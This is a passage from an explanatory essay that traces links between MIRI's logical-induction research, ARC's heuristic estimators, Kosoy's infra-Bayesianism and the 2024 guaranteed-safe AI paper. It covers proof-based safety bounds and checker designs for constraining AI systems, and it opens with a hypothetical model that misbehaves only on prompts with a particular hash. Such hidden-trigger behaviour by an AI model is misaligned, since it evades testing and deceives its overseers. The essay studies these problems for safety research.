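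ARC has described its work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability and formal verification, but it argues for estimates because sound bounds for large networks may be impossible to get. If a network takes *n* random bits, for example, every failing input adds 2⁻ⁿ to the probability of failure. Proving that this probability is below 2⁻ⁿ therefore means proving that no input fails, and no known method can do this efficiently in general. Or if a model misbehaves only on prompts with one particular SHA-256 hash, the heuristic estimate of the probability of misbehaviour is about 10⁻⁷⁷, and no known proof gives a bound anywhere near it.

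Less extreme bounds might be provable, and AI systems have become much better at proving things. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed training one model to translate mathematical texts into formal statements and another to prove them, using each checked proof to improve both. In 2025, systems from ByteDance and the start-up Harmonic each produced machine-checked proofs for five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The Signal project, with its millions of lines of Lean, showed that AI agents can also prove that a large compiled program meets its specification.

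All these proofs concern precise statements about things with short definitions or deliberate designs. Olympiad problems have short solutions because the people who set them choose ones that do, and the programmers who wrote Signal's code had reasons to believe it would work. Nobody designed a language model's weights so that a short proof could show its failures are rare. Better provers can find proofs with less computation, but they can't help if every proof is impossibly long.

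However, nobody has shown that trained networks lack manageable proofs of useful bounds. ARC's pessimism about proof is a judgement based on how hard the problem looks, and provers have improved quickly enough that it could be wrong for some networks. The evidence so far supports that pessimism for claims about a whole language model, but much less for claims about systems in which a language model is only one component.

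In such a system, engineers may not need to know how often the network fails. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. A checker accepts a translation only if it comes with a proof that it behaves like the original, so a bad network only wastes time by producing translations that fail the check. They also mention replacing a network with ordinary software, either by having an AI write the program or by extracting the algorithm the network has learned.

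Both options need a specification that a computer can check, which exists for a program translation but not for most advice, persuasion or long-term plans. For those, a developer may have to choose between a sound bound too weak to act on and an estimate that could be far too low. A very low estimate can still be a reason to test a system further or to prefer it to a system with a higher estimate, but it is a poor reason to run a system whose failure would be irreversible, unless the estimator has been accurate on trained networks of the same kind.

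## Evidence of influence between the two research programmes

Paul Christiano helped to prove the 2013 result about probabilities that describe themselves, and nine years later he helped to set out the approach behind heuristic estimators. Guaranteed-safe AI and MIRI's work on logical uncertainty both deal with probability, proof and limited computing power, but that doesn't show that one grew out of the other, because people in different fields often use the same words or mathematics without having read one another. A citation, an acknowledgement, or a method that someone says they adapted would be better evidence. One chain of citations, through the work of the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, connects logical induction to the 2024 paper that defined guaranteed-safe AI, though that paper retains little of logical induction.

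### What the 2024 paper credits

Dalrymple and colleagues write in their acknowledgements that Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple met at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and discovered how similar their plans for safe AI were. They call this "a key causal factor in this paper's creation". The paper therefore gave a common name to plans that already existed. Its seven central examples, none of which came from MIRI, include Christian Szegedy's 2020 proposal for training AI to formalise mathematics and a 2023 paper by Tegmark and Omohundro.

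Dalrymple also thanks Eric Drexler for the Open Agency Model of 2023, in which different parts of a system write the specification, solve the problem and check the solution. In MIRI's 2013 problem, by contrast, the agent that designed the successor also had to approve it. The co-authors don't claim to have invented their three-part design. They say the first system with separate parts for modelling the world, specifying a goal and verifying a solution was arguably the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961.

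Their survey of related work covers these fields:

- computational learning theory
- formal verification of AI systems
- program synthesis, which derives programs from specifications
- automated theorem proving and planning
- probabilistic programming, in which a world model is a program that makes random choices
- safety engineering
- "boxing", which keeps an AI from acting on the world directly

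Logical induction does not appear there. The reference list also omits the 2016 paper and the 2013 papers on the Löbian obstacle and probabilistic reflection.

Dalrymple and colleagues did cite other work by the same people. They cite papers Garrabrant co-wrote on Goodhart's law (that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it) and on AI systems that acquire goals of their own in training. They also cite a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky on corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Their list of early warnings includes Yudkowsky's 2001 work on friendly AI and a 1959 paper by I. J. Good, but not Good's 1950 discussion of logical omniscience. They use this literature to discuss why AI may be dangerous and what to specify, not how to bound a probability.

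The paper contains no evidence that it drew on logical induction, and the older sources it cites are enough to explain the guarantees it proposes. A reference list can't rule out, however, that some of the seventeen co-authors had logical induction in mind.

### Older sources of probability bounds

Engineers have long calculated failure probabilities with fault trees, diagrams of how component failures combine to make a system fail. Dalrymple and colleagues cite a 1975 introduction to the method. If a system needs only one of its two sensors, and each sensor fails at most once in 1,000 uses, then both fail together at most once in a million uses, provided their failures are independent. The engineer has to justify assuming independence, whereas it is the starting assumption in a heuristic estimator.

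In 1994 Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published a logic for stating and checking claims about time and reliability. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest it as one language for safety specifications. Its sentences can include a probability and a deadline, such as "the probability that the robot falls within four steps is at most 20%". Take the delivery robot from the earlier example, which moves towards the edge with probability 1/3 and away from it with probability 2/3, and start it two paces from the edge:

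1. It falls on the second step only if both steps go towards the edge, which has probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.
2. To fall on the fourth step, it must take three steps towards the edge and one away, without falling earlier. It can do this in two orders, each with probability (1/3)³ × (2/3) = 2/81.
3. It can't fall on the first or third step, so the total is 1/9 + 4/81 = 13/81, or about 16%.

The sentence is therefore true of the model, but would be false if the limit were 15%. This proof about a probability came six years before Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI.

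Computational learning theory gives another kind of guarantee. Suppose a program considers 1,000 possible rules and picks one that fits 1,000 random examples perfectly. The chance that any rule with an error rate above 1% fits them all is at most 1,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4%. So there is at least a 95% chance that the chosen rule is wrong on no more than 1% of new examples from the same source. Unlike the theorems about logical inductors, this one specifies how many examples are enough. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani's 1994 textbook on the theory, but note that the field usually bounds narrow measures of performance rather than harm in an open-ended world.

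The asymptotic guarantees are the part of the 2024 definition that most resembles logical induction, but they too have older sources. Dalrymple and colleagues cite a 2003 planning algorithm that converges on the best plan given enough time, and a 2005 successor that also provides guaranteed bounds. They also cite a 2006 paper on sequential Monte Carlo, which approximates a probability distribution with random samples and becomes more accurate as the number of samples grows. So planning researchers knew the difference between convergence and a bound well before 2016.

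Sanjit Seshia, one of the paper's co-authors, released a plan for verified AI with two colleagues in July 2016, two months before logical induction appeared, so the two programmes were developing at the same time.

### Kosoy's probabilities for hard computations

Kosoy, who had a MIRI email address, was working on logical uncertainty at the same time. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) opens with a friend offering you ten to one that 7614829, the number plate of a passing car, is not prime. You can't test this in your head, but about one number in 16 of that size is prime. You can also see that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it, which multiplies the chance by 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 and brings it to about 24% (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22%). At that probability the bet is worth taking, although you would lose it, since the number equals 271 × 28,099 and so is not prime.

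Heuristic estimates of twin primes use the same corrections for small primes. Number theorists had long reasoned this way, so the similarity is not evidence that the Alignment Research Center took the corrections from Kosoy.

Kosoy thought there was a strong case for giving probabilities to claims like this one, but a much weaker case for giving them to every mathematical sentence. Anyone can settle a bet on this claim by testing the number, and they know in advance roughly how long the test will take. Logical inductors also assign probabilities to sentences such as "an odd perfect number exists" (a perfect number, like 6, equals the sum of its divisors other than itself), but a bet on that sentence might never be settled. If there are no odd perfect numbers, no search will show it, and nobody knows whether there is a proof.

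Kosoy's theory therefore starts with a source of random questions, which become harder as a number *k* grows. Let *t* be 1 if the answer to a question is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P that runs in polynomial time is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q,

average of (P − *t*)² ≤ average of (Q − *t*)² + ε(*k*),

where ε(*k*) shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*k*. Under suitable conditions, Kosoy proves that such estimates are well calibrated and that they add and multiply much as ordinary probabilities do. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem also give nearly the same answers on average.

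Some problems have no optimal estimator of this kind. Kosoy constructs a version for problems where a fast program can produce random questions together with their answers, or with unbiased estimates of them. For example, nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers, but multiplying two primes quickly produces a number with known factors. The estimator generates many such questions, tries every program up to a certain length on them, and uses the one with the smallest squared error.

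Kosoy points out that this method owes more to learning theory than to MIRI's work on logic, so Kosoy and the guaranteed-safe AI researchers drew on a common source. The method's guarantee is asymptotic and holds only on average across questions, so it does not limit the error on any particular question.

### From traders to sets of probabilities

Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) clearly draws on logical induction. Kosoy describes the method as a generalisation of logical inductors, with the market renamed a forecaster and the traders renamed gamblers. As in logical induction, the forecaster sets its probabilities so that the gamblers together make no net profit. Kosoy also mentions similar ideas in defensive forecasting.

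Kosoy's "incomplete models", however, concern observations rather than logic. Suppose a machine prints pairs of digits, 00 or 11, and nobody can predict which pair comes next. An ordinary hypothesis has to give a probability for every digit, but an incomplete model can specify just the rule that the second digit of each pair copies the first. Formally, the model is the set of all probability distributions that obey the rule. Another incomplete model might require only that each of three possible readings has a probability of at least 10%. It would fit anything observed through a sensor that gives a random reading 30% of the time.

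Kosoy proves that if the true source of the observations fits one of a list of incomplete models, the forecasts converge on that model with probability 1. For example, if digits come in matching pairs, the forecaster learns that the second matches the first, even if it predicts the first badly. MIRI announced the result in *New paper* (2018) as evidence that the methods of logical induction are useful for predicting sequences "unrelated to logic".

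Kosoy then extended the idea from forecasting to acting in infra-Bayesianism, which appeared in August 2020, according to the dates on LessWrong's *infra bayesianism* page. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor credits Kosoy with almost all the ideas and theorems, and names logical inductors and the 2017 paper as background. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of possible environments and assumes that an adversary called Murphy will choose the worst of them. It picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward.

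One of Diffractor's examples shows why this needs more than a set of probabilities. An agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then has to say "heads" or "tails". The first environment pays 1 if the agent names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. The second pays 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails. When it lands heads, the second environment pays 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The expected rewards are:

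| Policy | First environment | Second environment | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agent should plan to say "tails" every time. But if the coin lands heads and the agent considers only what can still happen, each answer yields 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent has no reason to keep to its plan. Infra-Bayesianism solves this by having the agent remember how much it would have received in each environment if the coin had landed tails. Diffractor notes that this leads naturally to updateless decision theory, which Demski and his co-authors use in their work on trust.

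Kosoy was still interested in some of the questions MIRI had worked on. An agent that is part of the world can't hold a complete and accurate model of it, because the world includes the agent and perhaps other agents more complex than itself. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy hoped to apply infra-Bayesianism to this problem and mentioned reflection as another topic. But Kosoy's research programme had dropped uncertainty about unproved sentences, the problem logical induction was designed for, in 2017.

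### What reached guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues cite Kosoy once, where they recommend modelling human behaviour as a set of possibilities. They cite a November 2021 post that applies infra-Bayesianism to agents that are part of the physical world. It is one of nine works they cite for this kind of modelling, the oldest two of which date from 1984 and concern concurrent computer processes.

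The authors' words or references support each step from logical induction to this citation. But a verifier that takes the worst case over a set needs neither the traders from the 2016 work on logical induction nor the rule for updating after a coin toss. The last idea in this chain also had several other sources, so the 2024 paper could have included it even if nobody had invented logical induction.

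Infra-Bayesianism may have played a larger part in Dalrymple's thinking than one citation suggests. An April 2023 post, "Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment: An In-Depth Explanation", links to Diffractor's introduction to Kosoy's theory, a year before the 2024 paper. ("Davidad" is Dalrymple's online name.) The link alone doesn't show what Dalrymple took from the theory.

The theory projects in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme could also have drawn their ideas from more than one source. ARIA's *funded projects* page describes teams designing languages for world models, probabilistic specifications and proof certificates. It lists imprecise probability, which uses sets of probabilities instead of single ones, among the teams' areas of expertise. Infra-Bayesianism also builds on imprecise probability, as Diffractor says. If ARIA's models come to resemble Kosoy's, the reason may be that both draw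 on this older field. Two of the project leaders, Ohad Kammar at the University of Edinburgh and Fabio Zanasi at University College London, work in university departments rather than at MIRI, and Zanasi's project concerns diagrams of probabilistic processes.

### Christiano and Demski

In their 2024 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues cite two works that Christiano co-authored, a 2016 survey of AI safety problems and a 2022 paper on training language models with human feedback. They cite neither his 2013 result nor his 2022 paper on the presumption of independence. Christiano contributed to MIRI's early work and later worked at the Alignment Research Center, whose research plan is not among those that the 2024 paper brought together.

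Even in that connection, the two projects share an author and a subject more than a method. The 2013 probabilities cover every sentence at once and can't be computed, whereas a heuristic estimator is meant to run on a computer and consider one quantity at a time. Christiano may well have seen the second project as a continuation of the first, but his work on both doesn't establish that.

It is similarly hard to tell whether Dalrymple and colleagues influenced Demski. A few months after their paper, he stated a preference for proving safety properties of a whole system rather than of each action, which is close to what they want from a verifier. But he was explaining what he had learned from the Löbian obstacle, and MIRI's own results gave him enough reason to reach that conclusion.
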